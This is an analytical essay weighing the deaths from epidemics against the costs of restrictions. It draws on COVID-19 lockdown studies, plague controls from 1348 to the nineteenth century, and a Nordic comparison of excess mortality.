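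Robin Hanson, who had reached an estimate similar to Caplan's by a different method, was unconvinced. In *The Pandemic Monkey Trap*, he put the cost of prevention at 5.3 times the harm from deaths and lasting illness. He reasoned that spending on that scale would be justified only if each extra 1 per cent of prevention cut the harm by more than 5 per cent, which he thought crazy. He also doubted that governments can absorb advice about which measures work, and argued that if they can hear only "more" or "less", economists should say "less".

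Hanson's test is the right one for deciding whether to do slightly more or less prevention. But a return of that size is less implausible for an infection than for most dangers, because infections multiply. A 1 per cent cut in contacts, compounded over ten rounds of transmission, reduces new cases by nearly 10 per cent. The return on extra prevention could be large at one stage of an epidemic and close to zero at another, and a single average for 2020 doesn't show this variation.

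### What a lockdown forbids

Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, has a better answer to the point about fear. He wrote from the centre-left, accepted the mainstream estimates of how dangerous the virus was, praised the vaccines and granted that people would have been more cautious even without orders. *Reply to Akçay* (Godfrey-Smith 2021) describes the rules then in force in Sydney, where people who lived alone could nominate one visitor and could not change their choice. This was a relaxation of the earlier rules. He argued that young people left to themselves would not have gone back to normal, but would have come up with something better than that.

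Godfrey-Smith gave a similar reply about businesses in a draft of March 2021. If an official told him that his shop would fail anyway because no customers would come, he wrote, he would want to be allowed to try. An order to close can be a real loss even where fear would have emptied most shops, because it also closes the ones that would have coped, though his reply doesn't show that his shop would have been one of them.

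Godfrey-Smith's main argument in *Covid heterodoxy in three layers* (2021) is that governments, facing uncertainty, planned for the worst the virus might do but assumed that people would adjust to lockdowns and recover. He calls this simply an error. Most lockdowns began as closures of a few weeks, which have no terrible worst case, but a closure that lasts for months may have one. His chief example is a 13-year-old from a poor family who loses more than a year of school while luckier children move ahead. He also feared that prolonged economic disruption might lead to a breakdown of social order.

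Godfrey-Smith is right that planners should look at the worst case on both sides, but that doesn't tell them which is worse. The two also differ in timing. Hospitals can fill within weeks, and the deaths are irreversible, whereas a government can reopen schools once it knows more. This is a reason to close schools early and briefly under uncertainty, but not to keep them closed for a year. Godfrey-Smith mostly objects to long closures, and he allows that "short resets" may sometimes be worthwhile.

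Figures for national output leave out two further kinds of harm. One is the loss of basic liberties. Police in England and Wales issued 32,000 fines between March and the end of 2020, and authorities in Melbourne confined about 3,000 residents of public housing towers without warning, some of them for 14 days. The other is lost time, which affects people differently depending on their stage of life. An 18-year-old who loses a year and a half may miss the time when people find a career or a partner, and someone near the end of life may lose the last chance to see their family. Godfrey-Smith thinks that each whole life counts equally, young or old, but that because policy can only extend lives, it matters how much of a life is left and what the restrictions take out of it.

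Lawford-Smith (2022), in *Was lockdown life worth living?*, extends this argument with a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who preferred a century of extremely good life to an eternity in which the only good things were muzak and potatoes. If quality can outweigh quantity to that degree, she asks, did Australians have reason to give up much of what made their lives worth living for a lower risk of death? She notes that 59 per cent of Australia's COVID-19 deaths were among people past the average life expectancy. But an 80-year-old man can still expect to live about eight more years, and lockdowns are temporary, unlike Parfit's eternity. Lawford-Smith accepts that they are temporary, so she asks at what point their costs would outweigh their benefits. The answer again depends on numbers like Caplan's.

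### Whether the measures worked

*In Covid's Wake* (2025), by the Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, is the fullest case that Covid measures worked poorly. According to Undark's *Did Scientists and the Media Get Covid All Wrong?* (2025), the book argues that governments adopted many policies without good evidence and without properly weighing the harm they might do. In a review for the Cato Institute, Henderson stresses that the epidemiologist D. A. Henderson (no relation), who had worked on the 1957 influenza, was among those who warned before 2020 that such measures would achieve little and do great damage.

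Macedo and Lee's main evidence is a comparison of the 50 American states. Seven never issued a stay-at-home order. Many schools in the South, the Plains and the Mountain West reopened in the autumn of 2020, while nearly half of the country's public schools were still closed in March 2021. Yet Lee told a Harvard audience that Republican and Democratic states had no statistically significant difference in COVID-19 mortality before vaccines arrived (Harvard Gazette, 2025). According to the Claremont Review of Books, death rates did not vary with how quickly a state issued its order, how long the order lasted or how long schools stayed closed. Vaccination, by contrast, accounts for 47 per cent of the variation in mortality between states, and Penn LDI, a health policy institute, reports that the least vaccinated state had 1.6 times the mortality of the most vaccinated.

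This is good evidence that keeping schools closed for an extra half-year saved few lives, but much weaker evidence on whether restrictions had any effect at all. Lee recalled that Republican and Democratic states adopted similar measures at first, so the comparison is largely between more restriction and less. States also acted at different stages of their outbreaks. New York had a catastrophic spring because the virus had spread widely before officials imposed restrictions, and a simple comparison treats those deaths as evidence that the restrictions failed. Godfrey-Smith cites a study of 160 countries that found no link between strictness and death rates, but it has the same problem, because governments tend to tighten restrictions where outbreaks are severe.

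Critics have also attacked the book's treatment of other research. Science-Based Medicine objects that Macedo and Lee have told interviewers that no studies link strict measures to substantially fewer excess deaths, and accuses them of indifference to what happened in hospitals. Such studies do exist, whatever their quality. Florida, one of Godfrey-Smith's favourite examples, has also become less persuasive. It dropped nearly all its restrictions in September 2020 and ranked in the middle of the states for deaths until July 2021, then rose to around tenth after a severe summer wave. Sweden remains a stronger example. Its excess deaths in 2020 were about 7 per cent of all deaths that year, a higher share than in its Nordic neighbours but lower than in France, Italy or Britain.

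### Whether the public wanted them

The claim that people never wanted the restrictions is the weakest of the three, and Godfrey-Smith doesn't make it. He concedes that most people in Melbourne supported their long lockdown and that about 80 per cent of the British public backed the one of January 2021, and he calls this a challenge to his position. He replies that people may have been expressing solidarity more than approval of fines and policing, and that he would try to persuade them to care about their liberties again. He also cites an American survey in which people estimated their chance of dying, if infected, at 16 per cent on average, when the true figure was below 1 per cent. Support based on such a mistake is a poor guide to what people would choose if they knew the risk, though he doubts that the mistake explains most of the support.

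Some opponents of the restrictions argue instead from ordinary experience. Most people have about a hundred friends and acquaintances. If half of them catch a virus that kills one in 200, the expected number of deaths among them is 0.25, so most people will lose nobody they know, even though the closures affect their whole circle. They say many people, given a free choice, would have accepted the virus rather than the closures. That may well be true of healthy young adults choosing for themselves. But the United States has 3.3 million groups of a hundred people, and 0.25 deaths per group adds up to 825,000 deaths.

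## The view that medieval people had no choice to make, and what plague cities did later

Historians who object to the comparison mostly dispute its assumption that the people of 1348 weighed plague against restrictive measures. Eleanor Janega, a medieval historian at the London School of Economics, thinks they had no such choice. In the BMJ interview *Going Medieval* (2021), she said that medieval people knew the disease was contagious, but not where it came from or how to stop it. She expects they would gladly have accepted advice from someone who could go back and tell them what bubonic plague was and how to fight it.

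Renaissance historian Ada Palmer makes a similar argument in *Black Death, COVID, and Why We Keep Telling the Myth*, a June 2020 essay on Ex Urbe. She calls COVID-19 the first pandemic that any species has faced knowing what it was and how to fight it. After 1348, she writes, the poet Petrarch could only suggest that when plague returned, people should console themselves with the thought of dying in good company.

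This is a strong objection, but it applies to only a few years. Plague kept returning to western Europe until the 1720s, and governments learned ways to fight it. How they used those methods is much better evidence of how they weighed deaths against costs than anything that happened in 1348.

### What people believed and tried in 1348

The king of France asked the medical faculty of Paris to explain the plague. In October 1348 the faculty blamed a conjunction of three planets in Aquarius. It said that Jupiter, being hot and wet, had drawn evil vapours out of the earth, and Mars had set them alight. Others thought an earthquake in Friuli, in north-eastern Italy, had released the bad air. Both explanations relied on the theory that foul air causes disease, which Janega defends in *not every pandemic is the black death* (2020), a post on her blog Going Medieval. The theory fitted what people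 saw, because cleaner places did have less illness. But it led them to carry sweet-smelling herbs, which did not protect them from fleas.

People had reason to doubt the theory during the Black Death, since they could see the disease pass from the sick to the healthy. Richard Palmer (1978), in *The Control of Plague in Venice and Northern Italy 1348-1600*, found that city governments acted on this sooner than physicians did. In May 1348 Pistoia, a town near Florence, forbade its citizens to visit Pisa or Lucca, where plague had broken out, and refused entry to anyone from either city. It also banned imports of used cloth, restricted funerals and regulated butchers, whose work produced bad smells. Florence also restricted travellers and goods that year, according to *Osler and the Infected Letter*.

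Pistoia's rules complicate the no-choice view a little, because they show that a town in 1348 could think of a travel ban and was willing to give up its dealings with two neighbouring cities to try one. The council lifted the ban after three weeks, more likely because plague was already inside the walls than because it had given in to commerce, as a supporter of the tolerance view might argue. The council could choose to pass the rules, but it had no way of knowing that the travel ban might help and that the rules for butchers would not.

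People trusted flight more than any other remedy. The standard advice was to leave quickly, go far and be slow to return. Edward Worth Library's *Marseilles Case Study* notes that the rich were still following it in 1720, while the poor stayed behind and faced illness, unemployment and famine. In Boccaccio's *Decameron*, ten young people leave Florence for the country. People who abandoned their homes and relatives were not accepting the danger, although their flight also carried the disease to new places.

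Others decided to enjoy themselves while they could. Janega finds this understandable, since they knew of nothing that would help. Even people who dreaded the plague might therefore have carried on as usual.

### Higher wages for the survivors

A softer version of the tolerance view is that the plague, though nobody chose it, benefited society by making labour scarce and raising survivors' wages. Ada Palmer wrote her essay partly to attack this idea, which in 2020 was encouraging people to believe that letting COVID-19 kill people would lead to a period of growth. She argues that the evidence for rising wages came from small studies of a few places, mainly in England, and that elsewhere wages stayed level, fell, or began to rise before the authorities cracked down.

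She probably overstates her case. *Plague and Lethal Epidemics in the Pre-Industrial World* (2017), a research review by the economic historians Guido Alfani and Tommy Murphy, concludes that real wages rose across Europe in the medium and long run. Tax records from Piedmont and Tuscany also show that wealth became more equal. But in many places real wages fell at first, because governments passed laws to hold them down. England's Ordinance of Labourers of 1349 fixed pay at 1346 rates, as The Conversation describes.

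Thinly populated regions did worse. Spain's income per head did not lastingly exceed its earlier level until after 1820, and Egypt's irrigation system collapsed because too few people were left to maintain it. Peter Larson, a historian of medieval England, writes in The Cairo Review's *COVID-19* that Europe fell into a major recession in the fifteenth century, and that farmers and workers lost some of their gains as a result.

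Later plagues did not have the same effect on wages as the Black Death. The epidemic of 1629–31 killed so many skilled workers in northern Italy that employers could not replace them. Alfani, in *Plague and long-term development*, argues that it struck Italian manufacturers at the worst possible time, when they were facing growing competition from northern Europe.

Even where survivors gained, the gain was small compared with the risk of dying. Oxford University Press (2021) published an estimate that the Black Death killed about half the people of the known world and cut output by perhaps 40 per cent. On those figures, half the people shared 60 per cent of the output, so the average survivor had a fifth more income. Hardly anyone would accept an even chance of dying for that gain. If the plague killed only 40 per cent of people, the same fall in output left survivors no richer on average.

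Janega calls this sort of consolation survivors' bias in Going Medieval's *On collapsing time, or, not everyone will be taken into the future* (2020). Only those who lived, and their descendants, can look back on the benefits. A Genoese friar, Antero Maria di San Bonaventura, was unusually frank about them. After the plague of 1656–57, he wrote that Genoa had been so full that nobody could pray in church because of the crowds of poor people, and that the contagion served "the good governance of the universe". Alfani and Murphy quote him in *Pandemics and Institutions* (2020) to show that some people welcomed the deaths of the poor. He comes closest of anyone in this history to accepting mass death, though what he accepted was the death of other people.

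### Ragusa's thirty days

The Republic of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, depended on trade between East and West. The plague of 1348 may have killed two thirds of its people, according to Lukežić and Polašek (2021) in *Fairer and healthier world for everyone*. Keeping the port open risked another such disaster, but *The Old Port of Dubrovnik* (2002) points out that suspending trade during every epidemic would also have been disastrous.

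On 27 July 1377 the Great Council chose a middle course by introducing quarantine, a fixed period of isolation for people who might be infected. Under the rules described in *Learning from the past in the COVID-19 era*, anyone arriving from a plague area had to spend 30 days in a restricted place, on islands near the city, before entering. Citizens who visited the isolation area had to stay there for 30 days, as did anyone who brought food without the Council's permission. By 1383 Marseille was detaining arrivals for 40 days, and the word "quarantine" comes from *quaranta*, the Italian for forty.

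The delay fell mostly on travellers and merchants. The councillors came from trading families, so they were imposing part of it on themselves. They could instead have left the port open, or excluded suspect ships altogether, as Venice had done in 1374. Ragusa is therefore one of the few places in the fourteenth century where it is reasonable to infer a preference from a decision. The councillors chose to accept a month's delay to lower the risk of plague, though they could not know by how much. Plague still got in at times, and caused a severe epidemic in 1526.

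### Plague hospitals and health boards

In 1423 Venice built the first permanent plague hospital, or lazaretto, on an island in its lagoon. It opened another in 1468 for people and goods suspected of carrying the disease. The office that ran the state's salt monopoly paid for both, so Venetians of every class contributed through the price of salt.

Northern Italian governments also created permanent health boards to replace the emergency commissions of 1348. Milan had one before the mid-fifteenth century, and Venice from 1490. Richard Palmer describes how they worked. When a board heard of plague somewhere, it banned travel and trade with that place. Travellers from elsewhere had to show a health pass certifying that they came from an area free of plague. If plague got through, officials put a cordon sanitaire around the infected town or district, a guarded line that people and goods could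 not cross without permission or quarantine. They sent the sick to a lazaretto and kept everyone else apart as far as they could. By 1600 the boards of the different states were cooperating closely.

The boards, which often disagreed with the physicians, learned from watching epidemics, and in Palmer's judgement their measures suited the disease remarkably well. Janega's argument is therefore much weaker after the fifteenth century, at least for Italy. England was much slower, and had no public precautions against plague before 1518.

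Florence went furthest in the epidemic of 1630–31. Early in 1631 its board ordered most households to stay at home for 40 days and had food delivered to them. The city government paid most of the bill, according to Adbusters' *Surviving the Plague*. The board's court heard 566 cases between September 1630 and July 1631, and 60 per cent of the offenders were jailed for a time and released without a fine. The city had around 75,000 people, so there was less than one prosecution for every hundred inhabitants. This could mean that most people obeyed or that the police missed most of those who didn't.

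Resistance could be fiercer in the countryside. The economic historian Carlo Cipolla described how, in 1631, the inhabitants of Monte Lupo, a village near Florence, held a religious procession against the board's orders, and someone broke down the barriers that closed off the village. Besides facing restrictions, people lost their trade during epidemics, and often their possessions too, because officials burned bedding and other goods they thought might carry infection.

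Cipolla doubted that confining whole cities was worth the cost. He reasoned that if rats and their fleas carried the plague, keeping people at home could not stop it, and cities had halted their economies for nothing. Alfani and Murphy think this is too simple, because more recent research suggests that plague also passed between people, probably through human fleas and lice. If so, keeping people apart would have done some good, even though nobody knew why.

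Differences in death rates support the view that preventive measures helped. Florence lost about 12 per cent of its people in 1630–31, while Venice lost about a third and Milan nearly half. In 1656–57 health officials in Rome used cordons to keep some quarters free of infection, and the city did much better than others in the same epidemic, where 30 to 40 per cent died. The Kingdom of Naples lost about 43 per cent of its people, but its officials kept the plague out of most of Apulia. These comparisons can't rule out luck, or differences in housing and in the number of rats. But chance alone is unlikely to explain why the places with the most active officials did better so often.

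Islands make a better test, because officials could control who landed. *Venetian Rule and Control of Plague Epidemics on the Ionian Islands* reports eight epidemics there in the seventeenth century and three in the eighteenth. The nearby Greek mainland had only 14 years without plague in the eighteenth century. The islanders traded with the mainland constantly, but the Venetian authorities cut off all contact during outbreaks.

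War caused the boards' worst failure. Plague had not been permanently present in Italy since the mid-sixteenth century, and every later outbreak came from abroad. In 1629 French and German armies brought it back, and it killed about two million people in northern Italy, 35 per cent of the population there. Alfani and Murphy write, "Nobody has ever been able to quarantine an enemy army." They suspect that the long absence of plague had also left Italians more vulnerable, in which case the boards' earlier success made this epidemic worse.

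### The Habsburg military cordon

The Habsburg monarchy made the longest effort, on its frontier with the Ottoman Empire. From the early eighteenth century until 1871, soldiers guarded a line that eventually stretched about a thousand miles through the Balkans. Travellers could cross only at official stations, and the guards could shoot anyone who tried to cross elsewhere. At the stations, travellers waited about three weeks in ordinary times and six weeks or more when there was plague on the Ottoman side. Workers aired bales of wool and cotton, which people thought especially dangerous.

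The guards were mostly peasants who held land on the frontier in return for military service, so they and their families bore much of the burden. About 4,000 men were on duty in quiet times and up to 11,000 when plague was near. Even keeping 11,000 men on duty all the time would take only 1.1 million years of guard duty per century. The plague of 1629–31 killed two million people in northern Italy. If each of them lost 20 years of life, the total loss was about 40 million years. The guards would have been worth employing if they prevented one epidemic of that size every few thousand years.

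This rough calculation leaves out the delays to travellers and trade, which probably cost far more than the guards did. It also depends on how much of the protection from plague was due to the cordon. The Habsburg interior had no major epidemic while the cordon was fully operating and the Ottoman Balkans had many, but Transylvania, which lay on the frontier, had plague in 1755.

*The last great plagues in Europe* (Paul Slack, 2021) reviews the evidence on whether measures like these ended plague in Europe. Geneticists have recovered the bacillus from old burials, and their early results suggest that some strains had been in western Europe for more than a century when others arrived from the East. If so, frontier controls could not have kept the disease out completely. Slack concludes that quarantine probably worked locally, and that many quarantines together made epidemics much less likely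 to return. He adds that the measures were unpopular with taxpayers, and with infected people and their families.

### When merchants or doctors delayed the response

Marseille had one of the best quarantine systems in the Mediterranean when the *Grand Saint-Antoine* arrived from the Levant in May 1720. Several people had died during the voyage. The ship carried valuable cloth, and one of the city's leading magistrates owned part of the cargo. The Conversation lists false bills of health, corrupt officials, a corrupt doctor and pressure to unload among the failures. The bales came ashore without a proper quarantine, and within weeks plague was widespread in the city.

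By the time the authorities tried to cordon off Marseille on 1 August, at least 10,000 people had left, according to the Edward Worth Library. The epidemic killed an estimated 100,000 people in the city and the surrounding region. Convicts and enslaved rowers from the royal galleys cleared away the dead in return for a promise of freedom, according to Platform's *The Art of Plague and Panic*. The French government then sealed off Provence with troops, which Slack thinks may well have protected much of the rest of France.

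Marseille supports the tolerance view less than it seems to. The cargo's owners risked everyone's lives by unloading early, but they stood to gain the whole profit and bore only a small part of the risk. They may also have thought the risk slight, because ships with sick crews had docked before without causing an epidemic. Their decision doesn't show how the people of Marseille would have weighed a delayed cargo against the roughly even chance of dying that they ended up facing.

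In other cases the problem was disagreement over the diagnosis. During the Venetian epidemic of 1575–77, some physicians doubted that a disease that spread only by contagion, and not through corrupted air, could be "true plague". In June 1576 two professors from Padua persuaded the government that the disease wasn't true plague and to let them treat patients at home. Deaths rose sharply, and within weeks the professors had to stop. The epidemic killed about 50,000 Venetians, more than a quarter of the population.

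Malta had the same trouble a century later. In December 1675 a Valletta merchant's young daughter fell ill and died, and her relatives soon did too. Doctors argued for weeks about whether it was plague, and many people went on as normal. By the time everyone accepted the diagnosis, the disease had spread through the towns around the harbour. By the following summer it had killed about 11,300 people, roughly one in six of the island's people and more than any other epidemic in Maltese history.

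Plague had also broken out near the harbour in 1623, under the same rulers, the Knights of St John. Officials quickly isolated the sick and their contacts, and only about 40 people died. Speed was probably not the only difference, since early cases may have been easier to recognise in 1623, and a small outbreak can die out by luck. But the Knights' slowness in 1675 came from uncertainty about the facts, since they plainly didn't value Maltese lives hundreds of times less than they had in 1623.

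### Who decided and who bore the cost

*Perceptions of plague in eighteenth‐century Europe* (Slack, 2022) shows that European rulers unanimously insisted on rigid quarantine in the eighteenth century, even though physicians were deeply divided. Governments of very different kinds spent money, lost trade and risked unrest for centuries to prevent plague. This contradicts a premise in each of the popular arguments. People who lived with plague repeatedly put up with restrictions, so they are poor evidence that societies prefer mass death. Earlier societies also shut down economic life to contain a deadly disease, so the restrictions of 2020 were not the break with the past that the overpayment view supposes.

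It is much harder to tell whether the people under the restrictions were willing to bear the hardship they caused, because hardly anyone asked them. The poor suffered most. Once doctors noticed that plague killed more people in poor districts, officials began to treat the poor as its cause. They expelled beggars and vagrants, and locked up poor families on suspicion alone.

Confinement did not always make things worse for the poor. Alfani, Bonetti and Fochesato (2023), in *Pandemics and socio-economic status*, studied the plague of 1630 in Carmagnola, a town in Piedmont. In the lazaretto there, the poor were less likely to die than the better-off, a reversal of the usual pattern. Alfani and Murphy suggest that officials sent whole poor households there at the first suspicion of plague, which separated the healthy from the sick early and guaranteed them food. This may have made the families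 safer, but it doesn't mean they would have agreed to go.

Britain came closest to a public argument about this. After the plague in Marseille, Parliament passed the Quarantine Act of 1721, which allowed the government to put guards around infected towns and remove the sick from their homes, and made trying to escape punishable by death. An anonymous critic wrote that infection may have killed thousands but "shutting up hath killed its ten thousands". Edmund Gibson, the bishop of London, replied that there was no point in dwelling on rights and liberties while plague threatened everyone.

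The critics won, and Parliament repealed several clauses early in 1722, according to Ermus (2015) in *Plague Cultures*. The repeal is better evidence of public feeling than any Italian decree, but only the propertied classes had much influence in Parliament, and by then the epidemic in France was fading. Many opponents also believed that the measures would spread death instead of preventing it. The repeal shows that politically influential people in Britain disliked giving the government such powers against a danger that had not arrived, but not what they would have accepted if plague had reached London.

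Janega's favourite example of ordinary people choosing restrictions is Eyam, a village in Derbyshire. When plague arrived there in 1665, probably in a parcel of cloth from London, the villagers agreed to let nobody in or out, and outsiders left food for them at the boundary. Clergymen led the effort, and some of the wealthier residents had already left, so not everyone had the same choice. But the villagers who stayed accepted a greater danger to themselves to protect their neighbours, which is evidence against the idea that people will not bear restrictions. Eyam became famous because it was unusual, though, so it doesn't show how people across Europe behaved.

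The record is good evidence that governments were willing to impose heavy burdens to prevent plague, and some evidence that merchant elites were willing to bear them. It is weak evidence about everyone else. Complaints from taxpayers and people under guard don't establish whether they were willing, because someone can want the town to be safe and still resent being taxed or put under guard.

### The nineteenth-century case against quarantine

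By the end of the eighteenth century some critics thought it might be better to let plague run its course, as much of the Ottoman Empire did. Europeans had long condemned this approach as "Turkish fatalism", but Slack notes that it began to seem kinder than breaking up families by force. This is the closest any sizeable body of opinion came to the tolerance view, but many of these critics, like the American health officers of 1957, doubted that quarantine worked at all.

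John Bowring, an English politician and free trader who had travelled in Egypt, argued in *Observations on the Oriental Plague and on Quarantine*, an 1838 pamphlet, that people would always find ways around quarantine, especially where officials took bribes. He also gave examples of strict isolation that had failed. In one, during the plague of 1835, the ruler of Egypt shut up his harem, about 300 people, behind a cordon of 500 men. Seven people died inside, but only three of the men in the cordon died, although they were in constant contact with the infected town.

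That is 2.3 per cent of the people under protection and 0.6 per cent of those exposed. The figures are weak evidence against quarantine, because they rest on ten deaths and rats could have carried plague through a line of guards without any person crossing it. A medical reviewer in 1839 thought Bowring had made a strong case for an inquiry and no more. The reviewer pointed out that a disease might start from bad air and still spread from person to person, in which case quarantine would help somewhat.

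Neither Bowring nor the reviewer compared the financial cost of quarantine with the deaths it prevented. The more useful arguments were about making it cheaper. In 1847 a review of the French medical academy's report, *Rapport à l'Académie Royale de Médecine sur la Peste et les Quarantaines*, cited evidence that people who caught plague fell ill within ten days. If so, a 40-day quarantine held travellers at least 30 days longer than necessary. The reviewer also wanted to exempt ships if the port they came from was free of plague when they sailed. Reforms like these could remove most of the cost with little extra risk, so someone could support them without caring any less about plague deaths.

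Competition between ports was another difficulty. Austria had reduced quarantine at Trieste to a formality, and ships were going there instead of to Marseille and the Italian ports. When other governments proposed a conference to agree on a uniform quarantine period, the Austrian chancellor, Metternich, kept putting it off. A port with lax rules gained trade, but any plague it let in could spread far beyond it. Each port therefore had a reason to take more risk than all of them together would have wanted.

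Meanwhile the Ottoman government adopted quarantine in the late 1830s. Plague had recently killed up to 1,500 people a day in Constantinople and about a third of the inhabitants of Smyrna. *Plague-Contagion in Egypt, and Its Source*, a review from 1845, reports that the official gazette answered religious objections by arguing that nobody could prevent what Providence had decreed, but it was unreasonable not to use the means that Providence supplied. After quarantine began, plague almost disappeared from Turkish territory. The review credits quarantine, although plague may also have been retreating for other reasons. Either way, a government that Europeans regarded as resigned to plague adopted prevention once it thought prevention would work.

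Britain, by contrast, moved away from quarantine. *Plague and Quarantine*, an editorial of 1898, granted that completely isolating a country might keep plague out, but doubted that England would submit to this for even a week, because it depended on imports for its daily bread. By then British ports relied on inspecting ships and isolating only the sick, so Britain could reject quarantine and still try to prevent an epidemic. When plague reached Glasgow in 1900, health officials traced and isolated each patient's contacts and had rats killed across the affected districts. The outbreak ended with 16 deaths.

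## How people behave as a disease becomes deadlier

The history of plague controls is mostly evidence about governments, so it doesn't settle what ordinary people would do if a disease as deadly as plague spread today. People who hold the tolerance view expect the public to resist prevention even then. Their critics think people resisted COVID-19 measures because most were in little danger from the disease, and that a disease that killed half the people it infected would frighten nearly everyone into staying at home. The critics are probably right about distancing, but the Ebola epidemic in West Africa suggests that very frightened people will still fight some measures.

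### What it is worth to avoid a day's exposure

Suppose that someone who goes out for the day has a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching a disease that kills 0.5 per cent of infected people. Going out carries a 1 in 200,000 risk of death. At a value of a statistical life of $10 million, a common figure in American policy, avoiding that risk is worth $50. If the disease kills 50 per cent of infected people, the risk is 1 in 2,000 and avoiding it is worth $5,000.

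A typical American worker earns a little over $200 a day. For $50, many people would skip a restaurant meal but still go to work. For $5,000, almost anyone who could stay at home would, even though their values hadn't changed.

COVID-19 covered much of this range because it was far more dangerous to older people. In 2020 Andrew Levin and colleagues estimated an infection fatality rate of about 0.01 per cent at age 25 and about 5 per cent at 75. By the same calculation, avoiding a day's exposure is worth $1 to the younger person and $500 to the older one. They could disagree about whether to go to a party even if they put the same value on a life.

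People should also stay careful for longer when a disease is deadlier. At a fatality rate of 50 per cent, a day at home is still worth $50 when the daily chance of infection has fallen to 1 in 100,000. If everyone relaxed at the same risk of death, a disease 100 times as deadly would settle at about a hundredth as many infections and kill roughly the same number of people each day. Real epidemics don't follow this pattern exactly, because people learn of the danger late and can't avoid every contact.

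The sum leaves out, among other things, how much money people have. A month at $5,000 a day comes to $150,000, which most people do not have, and someone who buys food with each day's earnings may have to go out whatever the risk. Economists also estimate the value of a statistical life from small risks, so it is at best a rough guide to how people treat large ones.

A simple weighing of risks and benefits also leaves out fatalism. People who expect to catch the disease tomorrow anyway have much less reason to stay in today. In a field experiment in Malawi, the economist Jason Kerwin told people the true risk of catching HIV from unprotected sex, which most of them had greatly overestimated. On average they then took slightly more risks, as one would expect if people weighed risks against benefits. But those with the highest initial estimates took fewer, apparently because they had thought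 infection inevitable and now saw some point in being careful. A very deadly disease could therefore make some people reckless if they saw no way to escape it, like those who decided to enjoy themselves during the Black Death.

People deciding how careful to be don't fully count the harm to those they might infect. Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, told Chicago Booth, the university's business school, that people take precautions only until the inconvenience equals the benefit to themselves.

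*The economic and health impacts of contact tracing and quarantine programs* (Barak, Gallo and Langtry, 2022) reports on an online game played by 731 Americans. In each round, players chose an activity level from 0 to 100, earning a point for each unit of activity and losing 150 points if they caught the disease. When tracing and quarantine were optional, 80 per cent joined the tracing scheme, but only 52 per cent of those it alerted went into quarantine. The rest became more active, because they knew they had the disease and could not catch it again in the next round. Making both tracing and quarantine compulsory reduced infections without reducing average activity.

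Losing points in a game is very different from risking a life. Although people with a disease as deadly as plague would mostly be too ill to go out, anyone who did would do far more harm than someone with COVID-19. As a disease becomes deadlier, fewer people need to be ordered to be careful, but it becomes more important that those people comply.

### Why the shops emptied in 2020

If fear drives caution, people should have stayed away from shops in spring 2020 even where no law required it. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, tested this with mobile-phone records of visits to 2.25 million American businesses. They compared similar businesses in the same commuting area but under different rules. For instance, Moline and Rock Island in Illinois had a stay-at-home order, while Davenport and Bettendorf, across the Mississippi in Iowa, did not.

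Visits fell by 60 percentage points, and the orders accounted for only 7 of those points. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the orders would have appeared to cause a fall of about half, because governments issued them just as people were becoming frightened. Visits began to drop before most of the orders took effect, and they fell further in counties with more COVID-19 deaths. Customers also moved from busy shops to quieter ones in the same trade. Activity fell by about 8 per cent when governments imposed the orders and rose by only about 5 per cent when they repealed them.

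The border comparison probably understates the orders' effect. *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19* points out that households may take a lockdown as a sign of how serious the outbreak is. If someone in Davenport stayed home because Illinois had shut down, Goolsbee and Syverson's method counts that as a voluntary choice. Phone records also show little about factories or whether people spent more on each trip.

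Some researchers found larger effects. Goolsbee and Syverson mention a study by Gupta and colleagues that attributed 60 per cent of the fall in employment to state policies, although employment may have started falling before those policies began. They also cite evidence that in South Korea, which had no large lockdown, employment fell most in the regions with the worst outbreaks. *Japan's voluntary lockdown* lists further American studies that found little difference between places with and without orders. Fear probably caused more of the fall in shopping that spring than the orders did, but researchers agree less about jobs.

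The balance could change later in an epidemic. Schulte, Leithäuser and Mohring (2026), in *Estimating the effect of self-protection on transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2*, fitted a model to infections and intensive-care numbers in four German states in 2021. Most of the time, rules reduced transmission more than people's own precautions did. When intensive care was fullest, though, those precautions cut transmission by a further 68 to 82 per cent. The model assumes that people respond to intensive-care numbers, so the results can't prove that they did. But the $50 sum would also lead us to expect people to relax when the danger is low and protect themselves when it is high.

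### Sweden and its neighbours

Sweden kept most schools, shops and restaurants open in 2020 and relied largely on advice, while Denmark, Finland and Norway closed schools and many workplaces. Sweden did limit public gatherings, ban visits to care homes and move older students to distance learning.

The University of Copenhagen's *Social distancing laws cause only small losses of economic activity* (2020) compares bank transactions in Denmark and Sweden during the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic. Spending fell by about 25 per cent in Sweden and by 4 percentage points more in Denmark. Young Danes cut their spending by around 10 per cent more than young Swedes, while elderly Danes cut theirs by around 5 per cent less than elderly Swedes. The researchers think that the young had little reason to be careful until the law made them, and that the old felt safer going out when fewer people around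 them were infectious.

Comparing people who faced very different risks in the same epidemic provides some of the best evidence on how people would react to a deadlier disease. If a disease were as dangerous to the young as COVID-19 was to the old, young people would presumably behave more like elderly Swedes, and a lockdown would change their behaviour much less.

Deaths are harder to compare. Forthun, Madsen and colleagues (2024), in *Excess mortality in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden during the COVID-19 pandemic*, estimated excess deaths per 100,000 people, adjusted for age and sex:

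| Country | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 75 | 17 | 25 | 117 |
| Denmark | 1 | 33 | 52 | 86 |
| Finland | 15 | 45 | 130 | 190 |
| Norway | 6 | 27 | 88 | 121 |

Sweden did much worse than its neighbours in 2020, with nearly 70 more deaths per 100,000 people, or about 7,000 in a country of 10.4 million. Over three years, however, its total was close to Norway's and well below Finland's. The margins of error on these totals are wide, and Sweden's ranges from slightly below zero to 240. *The aftermath of COVID-19* uses a different baseline and also puts Sweden level with Norway and Denmark, with Finland twice as high.

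Opponents of lockdowns can reasonably conclude that Sweden's neighbours postponed many deaths without preventing them. All four countries lifted their restrictions in early 2022, and large numbers of Danes, Finns and Norwegians then caught the virus. But postponing a death has value, which a three-year total doesn't measure. If someone died in 2020 instead of 2022, the extra death in the first year cancels the missing one in the third. Forthun and colleagues suggest that Sweden's figures were low after 2020 partly because some of its frailest people had already died. If a disease mainly killed healthy young adults, the early deaths would not disappear from the total in this way.

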